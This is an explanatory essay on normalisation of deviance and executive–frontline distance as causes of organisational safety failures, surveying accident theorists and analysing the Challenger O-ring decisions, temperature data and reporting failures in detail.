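# Normalisation of Deviance and Executive Distance as Causes of Safety Failures in Companies

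## What normalisation of deviance and executive distance mean

Normalisation of deviance is the process by which people in an organisation come to accept a departure from a safety standard as normal because it has not yet led to disaster. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in a 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and writers on aviation, medicine, nuclear power and artificial intelligence have since used it. Executive–frontline distance is the separation between those who make decisions and those who do or watch the work, in reporting levels, location, knowledge and status. The idea has no single author, and parts of it appear across the literature on accidents, including Vaughan's work.

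People use both ideas to explain a safety oversight failure, which occurs when those responsible for checking on safety do not learn of a danger in time, or learn of it and do not act. A warning that never gets beyond frontline staff suggests executive distance. If everybody has read the warning and nobody finds it alarming, normalisation of deviance is the likelier explanation. Frontline staff are the people who operate, maintain, test or monitor the hazardous system, such as operators and fitters in a refinery, or researchers, evaluators and on-call responders in an AI company.

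### How a standard moves

Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, describes the core of normalisation of deviance in the shuttle programme. Engineers and managers together came to interpret their situation in a way that let them "carry on as if nothing were wrong", although they kept facing signs of trouble. Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, explains more exactly that "normalized" means engineers analysed evidence that a part was not performing as predicted and "reinterpreted it as acceptable and non-deviant".

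The standard therefore moves. When an anomaly appears, the people in charge of the part first treat it as a possible danger. They analyse it, find a local cause, and class the risk as acceptable. That decision sets a limit, which becomes a precedent when the next run goes well. People then judge the next anomaly against the last one accepted, which is a much looser test than the original design. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, calls the result "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

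Nobody in this sequence has to knowingly break a rule. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) write in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that the process "does not require villains". Vaughan found that the supposed violations she examined in the shuttle programme had followed NASA's procedures. A "waiver", which sounded to outsiders like ignoring a rule, was a signed and recorded document that engineers completed after an extra review.

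The widely used definition is looser. Schneier's *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* repeats a wording credited to Vaughan, in which people grow "so much accustomed to a deviant behaviour that they don't consider it as deviant", although they far exceed their own safety rules. That definition includes rule-breaking, whereas the deviation in the 1998 paper is technical. A component behaves differently from what its designers predicted, but the paperwork is in order. Both usages are now common, and they call for different evidence, such as counts of skipped checklist steps for the first and records of engineers re-rating an anomaly for the second.

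Production pressure is pressure from schedules, costs or competitors that makes safety work look like delay, and it helps to sustain normalisation of deviance. Barkett and colleagues say it shifts the burden of proof from those who want to proceed to those who want to stop. Vaughan thinks it acts earlier, by shaping what both engineers and managers regard as a sensible trade-off before anyone consciously chooses.

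A clean record is evidence of safety, but only weak evidence where disasters are rare. Barkett and colleagues go a little too far when they call the step from "no disaster so far" to "safe" logically invalid. If every run carried a one-in-nine chance of catastrophe, 25 runs would still all be clean about 5% of the time. A standard rule of thumb is that after *n* runs without a failure, the upper limit on the true risk, with 95% confidence, is roughly 3/*n* per run, so a hundred clean runs are still compatible with a 3% risk on each. The rule assumes that the runs are alike. When each run deviates slightly more than the last, the early successes are even weaker evidence about the next one.

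A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or a last barrier. People can read it as a sign that the system almost failed or as proof that the safeguards work. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind*, an article on patient safety, describes how hospital staff can report near misses, thin staffing or failing equipment, but no patient comes to harm and the practice continues. Over time, it becomes the ward's normal way of working.

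### What it can be mistaken for

Flight Safety Australia's *safety in mind normalisation of deviance* (2017) gives the example of a driver who checks messages at the wheel. Nothing happens, and after enough repetitions the habit feels safe. To extend the example, the driver might work for a delivery company that forbids phones at the wheel, and a passer-by might see the driver using one in the van at a red light.

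Suppose a delivery driver answers a dispatcher's message while driving. It is an error if the driver did it once without thinking, and a deliberate violation if the driver knew the rule but was running late and broke it. It is amoral calculation if managers know that drivers do this, have weighed the likely cost of crashes against faster deliveries, and keep quiet. It is normalisation of deviance if every driver has done it for two years, recruits learn it in their first week, and nobody at the depot would think to call it a breach. It is a sound revision if the company tested a dashboard mount with a one-tap reply, measured how long drivers looked away, found it no worse than tuning the radio, and rewrote a rule that had been too strict. A passer-by would see the same action in each case, so telling them apart requires knowing what people believed and why the practice changed.

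Before Vaughan's book, the accepted explanation of the shuttle accident was amoral calculation, in which managers break a rule when the gain exceeds the expected penalty. Heavier penalties should stop such managers, but they would not deter people who believe they are following the rules. Some cases do fit the model. Ford executives, for example, compared in writing the cost of redesigning the Pinto with a sum for the lives that would be lost under the existing design. But Vaughan also cites a review of seventeen cases of misconduct in public bodies, only two of which showed careful weighing of costs and benefits, and she concedes that researchers had little direct data on how people make such decisions. Both explanations can also apply to the same case, as when executives who fixed prices in the heavy electrical equipment industry knew it was illegal and still saw it as the normal way to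 do business there.

Sound revision is the harder case, because local departures from a rule are often improvements. *Compliance and initiative*, a study of a unit that makes radioactive medicines, describes operators who did not fully trust their automated equipment. To cope with leaks and other surprises, they added their own rules, including a knot and grooves in certain vials. An auditor comparing the work with the written standard could log each of these as a deviation.

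A sound revision rests on evidence about the hazard, whereas a normalised one rests on the fact that nothing has happened. The distinction is harder to apply in practice, because the shuttle engineers had run tests and calculations and believed they had such evidence. Even with tests on file, somebody has to judge whether they were designed to address the right question, which is far easier after an accident.

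### The four parts of distance

Vaughan writes that distance, "both physical and social", makes it harder for people at the top to know what others in the organisation do, and for those others to know what happens at the top. Frontline staff who don't know which problems would lead an executive to stop work may never send a warning.

Safety information is lost as it passes up through levels of management, because each manager shortens the report and can decide that a concern is not worth passing on. According to Vaughan, NASA's pre-launch reviews began at the lowest tier with thick packages of charts and day-long arguments. By the top tier they had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and the contradictory data had been dropped. Executives at that meeting were given a conclusion to approve, with very little information they could question.

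Physical distance limits what people see and overhear. Someone in another city does not notice a leaking valve or hear the worried conversation beside it, and learns of either only if somebody decides to write it down. Even a few metres can matter. Vaughan studied air traffic controllers near Boston who had worked close together in small, dark rooms and then moved into a large, bright one. They struggled to hear each other, and supervisors could not reach their controllers quickly enough. Eventually a group of managers and controllers had the middle of the room rebuilt.

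A reader who lacks specialist knowledge may not recognise a warning when it arrives. The same word can also mean different things to different groups. Vaughan reports that investigators took an engineer's memo containing the word "catastrophe" for a cry of alarm, but at NASA the word was a formal rating of what would happen if a part failed, and more than 700 shuttle parts had that rating. Executives without the specialist's training also depend on the specialist for their data, so they can challenge only what the specialist chooses to present.

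Low status can keep people from speaking up even when they know what they have seen. One NASA engineer, looking back, spoke of having had a duty to do everything possible to stop a launch, then added, "I'm not of that grade structure or anything." When junior people do speak up, senior people may discount the message because of who brought it. These effects do not require physical separation. People in an operating theatre stand round the same table, yet *Out of this world*, an article on what surgeons might learn from NASA, notes that theatres often have steep authority gradients.

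Executive distance therefore takes several forms, and reducing one does not necessarily reduce the others. A company can remove two layers of management without narrowing the gap in status, or seat its executives among the engineers without teaching them to read the test results.

Executive distance is also distinct from normalisation. In Vaughan's account, the people closest to the hardware came to accept the damage, and managers and engineers agreed about it for years. Distance kept anyone outside the group from noticing the trend and stepping in, through a mechanism she calls structural secrecy. An executive who moves closer to a group that has already normalised a danger may just adopt the group's confidence.

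The usual answer to that problem is independent oversight by people whose careers and budgets do not depend on the product shipping. But independence also puts overseers at a distance from the work. NASA's external safety regulators were independent, but they inspected infrequently and learned of a problem only if the agency's own engineers had defined it as serious. Barkett and colleagues point to the opposite danger, that overseers may work so closely with an industry for so long that the relationship turns collaborative and their checks lose their value.

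### From Turner and Perrow to Vaughan

The study of disasters as slow organisational events begins with the British sociologist Barry Turner. In *Man-made Disasters* (1978), Turner studied inquiries into British accidents over an eleven-year period and concluded that disasters incubate, with warning signs building up for years while people overlook them or explain them as part of normal life. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant prompted the American sociologist Charles Perrow to write *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some accidents are unavoidable, however good the management, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Small failures in these systems combine in ways that nobody foresaw, and one failure sets off the next before anyone can intervene. *Barry Turner* (Bills, Costello and Cattani, 2023) contrasts the foreseeable, preventable disasters that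 Turner described with Perrow's, which are neither. According to a commentator it quotes, Perrow seems to have worked without knowing Turner's book.

Vaughan's 1996 book kept Turner's account of failures building up over a long time and added a record of how insiders judged each warning sign when it appeared, which the inquiries had mostly lacked. She had been looking for misconduct, but in the archives "I found something completely different", she told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Her practical conclusion differs from Turner's and Perrow's. Perrow would redesign the riskiest technologies or give them up, while Vaughan wants to change the conditions under which people decide, since new managers in the same posts would face the same pressures and, she expects, make the same mistake.

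### Why the kind of evidence matters

Most evidence on either idea comes from organisations that researchers chose because they had failed. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 chemical plants have let a safety standard slip, and that ten plants explode for unrelated reasons. On average, investigators will find a slipped standard at eight of the ten. Each report will be accurate, but together they will look like evidence that slipped standards cause explosions. Inquiries can show how often standards had slipped before a disaster. To show that this raises the risk, researchers also need to know how often organisations that let standards slip avoid disaster, and how often those that keep to their standards suffer one.

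Researchers in the field acknowledge limits in the evidence. Barkett and colleagues chose their three historical cases for the quality of the records, and say the cases show how the dynamics operate, "not how often they end in failure". Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, used studies from high-risk industries to build a framework of contributing factors, including production pressure and the lack of bad consequences. They call the framework preliminary. Vaughan observes that people typically define failures in retrospect, and that the field lacks comparisons between organisations that do similar work under similar constraints, where one fails and the other stays safe.

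Her own comparison is between the shuttle programme and American air traffic control, which was also chronically short of public money but avoided comparable catastrophes. The comparison is useful, but it covers only two agencies, and they differ in much besides their safety record. The shuttle was an experimental vehicle, while controllers handle standard aircraft, belong to a union and have a legal say in new technology. Records and surveys from organisations that have not had a disaster can provide further comparisons. Experiments can also test whether a lucky escape changes the next decision, though in settings much simpler than a launch centre or a refinery.

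## Theories of how standards slip and how warnings are lost

### From one decision to a precedent

Vaughan's 1996 book describes a cycle in which each accepted anomaly becomes the standard for judging the next. Someone in authority formally acknowledges the possible danger before the review, and someone formally accepts the risk after it. The system then runs again. This run matters as much as the review because, if it goes well, it seems to confirm that the reviewers were right.

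Reviewers can repeat this cycle for years without noticing how far the limit has moved. In *System Effects*, a chapter comparing the two shuttle losses, Vaughan attributes this to the pattern in which evidence reaches them. Some signals are mixed, as when a good run follows a bad one and suggests that the fix worked. Some are weak because they arose in conditions so unusual that nobody expects them to recur. Others become routine, and damage that appears often enough starts to look normal for the machine.

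A group also finds it harder to reverse a decision to accept a risk once colleagues know about it and the run has gone well, even when new data contradict the decision. Newcomers may object at first, then learn the reasoning and go along with it.

The cycle does not operate on every hazard. According to Vaughan, NASA always stopped flying to fix problems that plainly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct, but kept flying with ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. This implies that standards should seldom slip where the danger is plain.

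### Other routes to the same edge

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes how work can drift towards danger without the meetings, files and signatures that Vaughan's cycle needs. He pictures work as moving within three boundaries, beyond which the company goes bankrupt, the staff cannot cope with the workload, or the work is no longer safe. Staff constantly try small variations in how they do things, which he compares to the random movement of gas molecules. Managers push them away from bankruptcy, and staff look for the easiest way to work. Both pressures lead towards the safety boundary, and in his diagram only safety campaigns push back. People feel cost and tiredness every day, but they may not see the safety boundary until they have crossed it.

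Backup protections help to hide slipping standards. In a system with several layers of defence, someone who disables one layer sees no effect, so each department can let its own safeguard lapse without noticing a problem. Whether one person's shortcut is safe then depends on which shortcuts other people have taken. Rasmussen gives the example of the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge. People responsible for areas such as cargo, passenger numbers and timetables had each tried to save money at different times, and none of them could see the combined result.

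Practical drift is the gradual departure of local practice from written procedure. The idea comes from Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000), a study of how two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. In Snook's account, planners write rules for a closely coordinated operation, but on most days the units hardly depend on each other, so each adapts the rules to its own job, sensibly and without harm. When the units later do depend on each other, each assumes that the others still follow the original rules.

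Starbuck and Milliken (1988) argue in *Challenger* that success itself does much to make standards slip. Repeated success changes what decision-makers believe about the odds of succeeding again, and engineers and managers, who have partly different goals, keep adjusting the system in light of that experience. They argue that this "fine-tuning" lowers the real odds of success and continues until something serious breaks. An article in NASA's own magazine (NASA, 2013) gives a similar history of rocketry. Reviews and cross-checks made the vehicles more dependable but also more expensive, and engineers and managers under pressure to save money later cut back on these checks.

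Sidney Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, draws several of these ideas together as "drift into failure". His example is the Alaska Airlines MD-80 that crashed off California in 2000 after the screw-and-nut assembly that moved its tailplane wore out. In the 1960s the manufacturer had recommended greasing this assembly every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval was 700 hours in 1985, 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991, 1,600 in 1994 and about 2,550 from 1996. No step after 1985 lengthened it by more than 60%, yet the final interval was seven or eight times the original. Dekker attributes this steady lengthening to uneven feedback, since an airline can immediately measure the time and money a longer interval saves, but nobody can measure how much it reduces safety.

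The five accounts differ over what moves and why.

| Account | What moves | What moves it | Where it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaughan | The limit that reviewers accept | Precedent, ambiguous evidence, schedule | Successive risk reviews |
| Rasmussen | Daily work, towards a boundary nobody sees | Cost and effort | The state of each safeguard |
| Snook | Practice, away from the written rule | Local convenience | Observed work set beside the rulebook |
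| Starbuck and Milliken | The safety margin | Confidence after success | Margins over time |
| Dekker | Often the official rule itself | Scarcity, competition, one-sided feedback | Successive editions of the rule |

An auditor who compares the work with the rulebook could catch the drift Snook describes but would miss the kind Dekker describes, because the rules have changed along with the work. Dekker's example fits his theory slightly less well than he suggests. He writes that the airline broke no rules in lengthening its maintenance intervals, but the recovered screw showed no evidence of adequate greasing at the last scheduled lubrication. Mechanics may have missed or botched that task at the end of the long drift, and an ordinary audit might have found that.

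The theorists also disagree about why drift continues. A common explanation is that organisations forget, as attention fades after an accident and old habits return. Vaughan thinks this neglects outside pressure, which in NASA's case came from budgets and goals that the White House and Congress set. In Snook's account, drift happens without such pressure, given enough time and units that rarely have to work together. If Vaughan and Rasmussen are right, reminding people of past disasters will have a limited effect. Rasmussen makes the same point about safety campaigns, which he thinks work only while they are kept up.

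### How much a clean record proves

In most of these accounts, people treat past success as proof of safety. If each run carries the same independent chance of disaster, *p*, the chance of *n* safe runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The shuttle flew 24 times without a disaster before Challenger was lost. If the risk on each flight had been 4%, the chance of such a record would have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38%, so many organisations running that risk would have a clean record to cite as proof of safety.

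The same formula gives the largest risk that the record leaves reasonably open. Setting (1 − *p*)²⁴ equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of 0.117, so after 24 safe runs the 95% upper bound on the risk is still about 12% per run. (The 3/*n* rule of thumb gives 12.5%.)

A clean record is still some evidence that the risk is low. If a manager thinks the risk per run is equally likely to be 4% or 0.1%, then after 24 safe runs the manager should be about 72% confident in the lower figure. That is higher than the initial 50%, but it is weak grounds for removing a safeguard.

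All of this assumes a constant risk, but in the drift theories risk changes over time. Suppose the first run carries a risk of 0.5%, and people then trim the margins a little each time, so that each run is 15% riskier than the one before. The chance of 24 safe runs is about 38%, the same as with a constant 4% risk, but the 25th run now carries a risk of about 14%. Counting successes therefore can't distinguish the rising risk from the constant one.

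A sudden change in conditions is even harder to judge from the record. Twenty-four safe runs in mild weather are very little evidence about a run in hard frost. Someone who knows the machine has to explain why frost should make no difference.

### How a warning loses its force on the way up

When the people doing the work misread their record, those further away often fail to catch the mistake. Vaughan attributes this to structural secrecy, the way division of labour, hierarchy and summary reporting hide information without anyone intending to hide it. She contrasts it with individual secrecy, in which people keep bad news from their superiors. At NASA, Vaughan writes, everyone knew about the recurring damage and its history, but overseers had difficulty judging how serious it was because their analysis came from the project groups that had already accepted it. The agency's internal safety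 staff could not run their own tests to challenge the groups' findings.

More layers of review do not necessarily help. Vaughan found that in the shuttle programme, reviewers at each level raised problems, the engineers fixed them, and the case went up to the next level with more supporting data. The reviews were meant to be adversarial and did improve the details, but they rarely delayed a launch, and each one left the original judgement better defended.

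Rasmussen, speaking as a control engineer, writes that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." Executives who manage a hazard through reports are limited by what those reports contain and by their own ability to understand them. Rasmussen recalls a marine safety official who worried, after a Scandinavian ferry accident, that safety might decline because banks and investors were increasingly running ships in place of shipping professionals.

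Warnings lose detail as each manager shortens a report, but fear of blame can weaken them earlier, when someone decides what to put in the first version. Rasmussen observes that people practically never follow rules to the letter, so after an accident investigators can easily find someone who broke one by doing the job in the usual way. Staff who understand this have good reason not to describe how they really work. A manager who wants to seem in control also filters bad news, softening a concern before passing it on. The next manager sees only the softened version and may soften it again, much as each of Vaughan's reviews starts from the last accepted limit.

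The chance of losing a warning rises quickly with the number of management levels it has to pass through. Suppose there are five levels, and each has an 80% chance of passing the warning on. The chance that it reaches the top is 0.8⁵, or about a third. No manager looks negligent, since each forwards four warnings out of five. Removing two levels would raise the chance to 51%. To get 90% of warnings through all five levels, each would have to pass on about 98%.

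These numbers are illustrative, and in a real company the losses would not be independent, because managers share a reporting template, incentives and many beliefs about what is worth worrying about. At the extreme, all five would pass the same 80% of warnings and drop the same 20%. More warnings would arrive than with independent losses, but the missing fifth would be the same kind every time. Repeating one of those warnings would achieve nothing, whereas with independent losses an engineer who sent a warning up three times would have about a 70% chance of getting it through at least once. In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2023) makes a similar point about safety barriers, which are often not fully independent, so the collapse of one can occasionally bring down the rest.

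### How acceptance and distance feed each other

The five-level example starts with somebody who thinks there is something to report, but normalisation can mean that nobody does. Dekker points out that before 1985, failing to check the MD-80's tail screw for wear every 2,500 hours could have counted as an incident. By 1996 the official interval had grown to about 9,550 hours, so a gap that mechanics might once have reported was now the schedule. Working conditions had become normal in the same way, so nobody had a reason to report them. Mechanics often greased the screw at night, high up in the basket of a lift truck, reaching through panels barely large enough for a hand. One of them had taken to wearing a head lamp. The airline owned a single home-made tool for the wear check, and its readings varied widely.

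If frontline staff see only one in ten real dangers as worth mentioning, and each of the four levels of management above them passes on 80% of what it receives, about 4% of the dangers reach the top. Removing all four levels would raise this only to 10%. Executives who shorten the chain of command will therefore gain little if frontline staff are no longer alarmed by most dangers.

Distance can also speed up normalisation. Executives who hear of no problems may conclude that they can tighten the schedule or cut safety staff. Vaughan describes this at NASA in the years after Challenger. As safe flights accumulated, people again came to see the shuttle as routine, and cuts to safety staff seemed justified. The cuts weakened the trend analysis that NASA had set up to spot recurring problems.

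Dekker argues from the airline case that accidents in very safe industries grow out of normal work rather than incidents, so incident reports are of doubtful value for making those industries safer still. His own evidence doesn't quite support this, because it includes warnings more than thirty years apart. Within a year of the first flights, the manufacturer had received reports of far more wear than it had predicted, and had recommended regular wear checks in response. In 1997, mechanics measured the wear on the accident aircraft at exactly the permitted limit, and the airline returned it to service after a second, more favourable reading. The weakness was in the years between, when nobody required mechanics to record their measurements, so no one could see a trend.

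### Whether any history can be read as drift

Almost any organisation's past contains small departures from earlier standards. After an accident, an investigator can pick out the ones that point towards it and call them drift. Reiman and Rollenhagen, writing on bias in safety management, note that major accidents should have refuted theories of safety, but that people have explained them in hindsight as fitting an existing theory. *fallibility realised is not drift into failure*, a post on a safety blog, accuses a study of the 2010 Pike River mine disaster of accepting the idea of drift without question and then making the event fit it. *Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018) dismisses drift as "a mystifying construct" that ignores, among other things, the principles of engineering design.

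The way theorists define drift also makes the theory hard to disprove. *Drifting into failure* (Pruchnicki and Dekker, 2013) describes the period before an accident as one of rising "but essentially unrecognised" risk. If nobody recognised the risk, its absence from documents of the time cannot count against the theory. If fine-tuning continues until a serious failure, as Starbuck and Milliken hold, then any company that has not yet failed may still be drifting towards one. Dekker dates the start of the airline's drift to 1965, and so treats 35 years of flying as the lead-up to one crash. The theory can also accommodate opposite kinds of evidence. Vaughan treats two shuttle faults as normalisation of deviance, although engineers left a trail of worried memos about one and none about the other.

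Her best reply is the archived risk assessments, which show the accepted limit moving step by step. Engineers wrote them before the accident, so hindsight cannot have shaped them. They are good evidence that the slide happened, but whether such slides make accidents more likely is a different question. While defending an older accident model against the safety theorist Nancy Leveson, Hopkins draws a distinction that helps to separate the two questions.

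A necessary cause is one without which a particular accident would not have happened. Hopkins argues that prevention requires only identifying such causes, not predicting the future. This is a fair defence of accident investigation, but every accident has countless necessary causes. As he says himself, an injured worker would have escaped injury by not coming to work that day. The claim that smoking causes lung cancer is of a different kind, because it means that the two go together even after researchers have allowed for other explanations. An archive can support the first kind of claim about drift, but the second requires comparisons with organisations that had no accident, such as a count of how many other maintenance intervals airlines stretched over the same decades without losing an aircraft.

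### When adaptation keeps people safe

Organisations also stay safe partly by departing from their rules. Rasmussen notes that civil servants can go on strike just by working to rule, and that even operators in nuclear plants, where procedures are tight, regularly modify their instructions. Vaughan found that when national managers imposed standard changes that did not suit a local airspace, air traffic controllers asked how they could make the changes work there. She credits their improvisation with keeping the system working safely. Labelling an improvisation "resilience" when it turns out well and "drift" when it turns out badly does not explain the outcome.

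A better way to tell safe adaptation from drift is to look at how quickly people find out that they were wrong. Air traffic controllers improvise while the aircraft are moving, and a colleague whose airspace is filling up will object straight away. Space shuttle engineers learned most from damaged parts after a flight, and the damage might be lighter on the next flight for reasons unrelated to their repair. So adaptation should be fairly safe where feedback is fast and clear, and should turn into drift where it is slow and ambiguous. Researchers can test this prediction without waiting for accidents.

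It also fits Rasmussen's preferred remedy. He expects people under pressure to use up any extra safety margin, as drivers may do when their cars get better brakes. He would rather make the boundary visible and let people practise near it, and he suggests that working close to a known boundary may be safer than relying on a wide margin that erodes unpredictably. Starbuck and Milliken's argument, by contrast, gives more reason to worry about the trimming itself.

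Some findings would count against these theories. If records made before any accident showed that organisations tightened their limits after a run of successes as often as they loosened them, Starbuck and Milliken would be wrong that success drives the slippage. If limits slipped no faster under cost pressure, Rasmussen's gradients would be in doubt. If companies that let a standard slip went on to have no more accidents than similar companies that held to it, slippage would be real but mostly harmless. The case for executive distance would be weaker if, among organisations facing similar hazards, serious warnings were lost no more often in tall hierarchies than in flat ones.

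Vaughan suspects that standards slide more often than people imagine, but says that researchers know much less about organisations that began to slide and then turned back. Those cases would be informative, because if organisations often turn back without a disaster to prompt them, fine-tuning does not have to continue until one happens.

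## The Challenger and Columbia investigations

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in the right-hand booster rocket, where two rubber rings, called O-rings, should have held it in. Engineers had been finding damaged O-rings after flights for more than four years, and Vaughan drew her theory from the assessments they wrote each time.

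Vaughan calls her study a historical ethnography. She used original NASA documents, interviews gathered by a presidential commission, the official reports of 1986 and her own interviews. She put the decisions in chronological order and asked what each group knew at the time and which rules it was following, whereas an accident inquiry usually starts from the wreck and works back to the decisions behind it. A memo that looks damning after the explosion may look routine when read with others from the same month.

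Vaughan worked forwards in time, which gives her account some protection against hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more foreseeable once it has happened. The account is still open to selection bias, because she followed the part that failed.

### The O-ring record

Most of the figures below come from the Rogers Commission's 1986 *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. The designers had expected putty to keep any hot gas from reaching the O-rings, and the joint to close more tightly as the pressure rose. In a 1977 water-pressure test, the joint instead opened by as much as 0.052 inches, on rings a little over a quarter of an inch thick. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, did not believe the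 opening would cause serious trouble, and the basic design stayed the same.

In 1980 NASA rated the shuttle's booster joint as having a backup seal, the second O-ring. Marshall's managers withdrew that rating in December 1982, after further tests showed that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened. Headquarters then signed a waiver so that the shuttle could keep flying with one dependable seal. Managers at both Marshall and Thiokol still considered the second ring a backup in all but the worst cases.

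Each booster had a nozzle joint at the bottom and "field joints", which crews assembled at the launch site. Challenger was lost because a field joint failed.

| Flight | Joint temperature | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 70°F | First erosion of a primary ring in flight, 0.053 inches deep, in a field joint | No mention at the top-level review for the next flight |
| 41-B, February 1984 | 57°F | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | First formal acceptance of "some O-ring erosion" |
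| 51-C, January 1985 | 53°F | Hot gas past the primary ring in two field joints; first heat damage to a secondary ring | "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| 51-B, April 1985 | 75°F | A nozzle joint's primary ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches; the secondary ring eroded too | A formal "launch constraint", which the booster manager waived for every later flight |

The 1984 acceptance set a limit on damage to the rings, although the design had allowed none. Thiokol had calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and in the laboratory a ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5%. A year later the nozzle ring lost nearly twice the calculated maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, told the Commission that the calculation had assumed the ring would seal, and this one had not. NASA blamed the pre-flight leak check, changed it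 and continued flights.

The leak check complicates the view that people ignored a part that was slowly getting worse. Technicians tested each joint by pumping in air, which could blow holes in the putty that hot gas later jetted through. NASA raised the air pressure in steps because a low-pressure test could miss a bad ring hidden behind the putty. As the pressure rose, the share of flights with nozzle-joint damage rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Witnesses from both organisations said they had understood that higher pressure caused more damage. They had accepted more frequent damage to be more certain that the ring was seated, which is a defensible engineering choice if the damage is harmless.

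After the cold flight of January 1985, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, described the grease between the rings as black as coal, a sign that gas had got past the first ring before it sealed. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made this more likely. Its engineers then tested how well a squeezed ring sprang back when the metal moved away from it. At 100°F the ring kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. In flight, the second ring could be relied on to seal only within the first 0.17 seconds.

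By the summer of 1985 the people closest to the joint no longer agreed that it was safe enough. In July, Boisjoly wrote to his vice president that the company had "mistakenly accepted" flying without fear of failure, and that a field joint could fail and kill the crew. Thiokol set up a task force, whose members soon complained that other departments were obstructing them. One manager opened his October report with the word "HELP!" In December, with no fix ready, Thiokol asked Marshall to close its O-ring problem reports. Brian Russell, the engineer who had drafted the request, told the Commission that he wanted to close the unsolved problem because he had been asked to.

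### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the forecast temperature for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. That evening they held a conference call with Marshall and the launch site at Kennedy Space Center. According to testimony to the Rogers Commission, the engineers presented about fourteen charts, a few of them handwritten, and Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F.

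George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the contractor's advice but would not launch against it. Mulloy argued that the data did not change the existing case for flying. He later said that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one, and that a 53°F limit might have grounded the shuttle until April.

Thiokol's managers asked to leave the call for five minutes and stayed off for about thirty. Boisjoly went through his photographs of the soot again and a colleague sketched the joint, but both gave up when they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision, and at about 11 p.m. the company recommended launching.

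Flight reviews normally required the contractor to show that the hardware was ready. Lund testified that on that night "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he noticed the reversal only days later. Boisjoly described the same reversal. When someone on the call asked him to quantify his concern, he said he could not. His lack of numbers would normally have been a reason to wait, but under the reversed rule it became a reason to launch.

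### What the temperatures could have shown

The people on the call compared only the flights that had suffered damage. The weakest point in the engineers' case was one of these flights, in October 1985, when gas got past a ring at 75°F. Because damage had occurred on warm days as well as cold ones, temperature did not seem to matter. The comparison should have included the undamaged flights, just as a study of organisations that have failed should include some that have not.

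The Commission found field-joint damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on three of the twenty at 66°F or above. (The boosters from one of the twenty sank before anyone could inspect them.) If temperature had no effect, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones, out of 23 inspected, would be about 0.4%. The leak check does not explain the pattern. Among the fifteen flights after NASA raised the field-joint leak-check pressure to its highest level, all four cold flights and two of the eleven warm ones had damage, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time.

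In 1989, the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley fitted a curve relating temperature to damage on the 23 earlier flights and extended it to 31°F, the joint temperature at Challenger's launch. They estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at that temperature, compared with about 2% at 60°F. The estimate for 31°F depends heavily on the shape of the curve, because the coldest earlier flight was 22 degrees warmer.

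The link between cold and joint damage looks clearer in hindsight than it did at the time. A count of damage in every joint, including the nozzle joints, would have shown it on all four cold flights but also on ten of the nineteen warmer ones, a split that would arise by chance about 11% of the time. To see a clearer pattern, an analyst had to know to exclude the nozzle joints. Thiokol's engineers had grounds to do so, since they had written in August 1985 that the field joint was the greater danger. The record therefore supports the modest conclusion, which the Commission also reached, that the information needed for a strong warning existed but nobody had put it together.

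### What the launch officials had not been told

NASA managed the shuttle in levels. Project managers such as Mulloy were at Level III, the programme manager in Houston was at Level II, and headquarters was at Level I. After the accident, four senior officials told the Commission's chairman that they had not known of Thiokol's objections before launch. They were Jesse Moore at Level I, Arnold Aldrich at Level II, the director of the Kennedy centre and the launch director. Moore, Aldrich and the launch director also had not known about the launch constraint or Mulloy's waivers of it.

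At about 11.30 that night, shortly after the conference ended, Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, rang Aldrich. They told him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy explained the omission by saying that the launch rules covered the weather in the recovery area but set no limit on joint temperature, so he regarded the O-rings as a Level III matter that Level III had settled.

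This looks like structural secrecy, and Aldrich gave another example. The booster project had already decided to accept O-ring erosion, so it did not class the erosion as an anomaly or report it through the system that carried anomalies up to his office.

Structure does not explain all of this. Reinartz's deputy urged him that evening to alert Aldrich, and Reinartz told the Commission that it had been his decision not to. NASA also required launch constraints to be reported to Level II, but this one was not. The Commission complained of a tendency at Marshall to contain serious problems instead of passing them on. The testimony does not settle whether Reinartz thought the problem was solved or preferred that nobody above him look at it.

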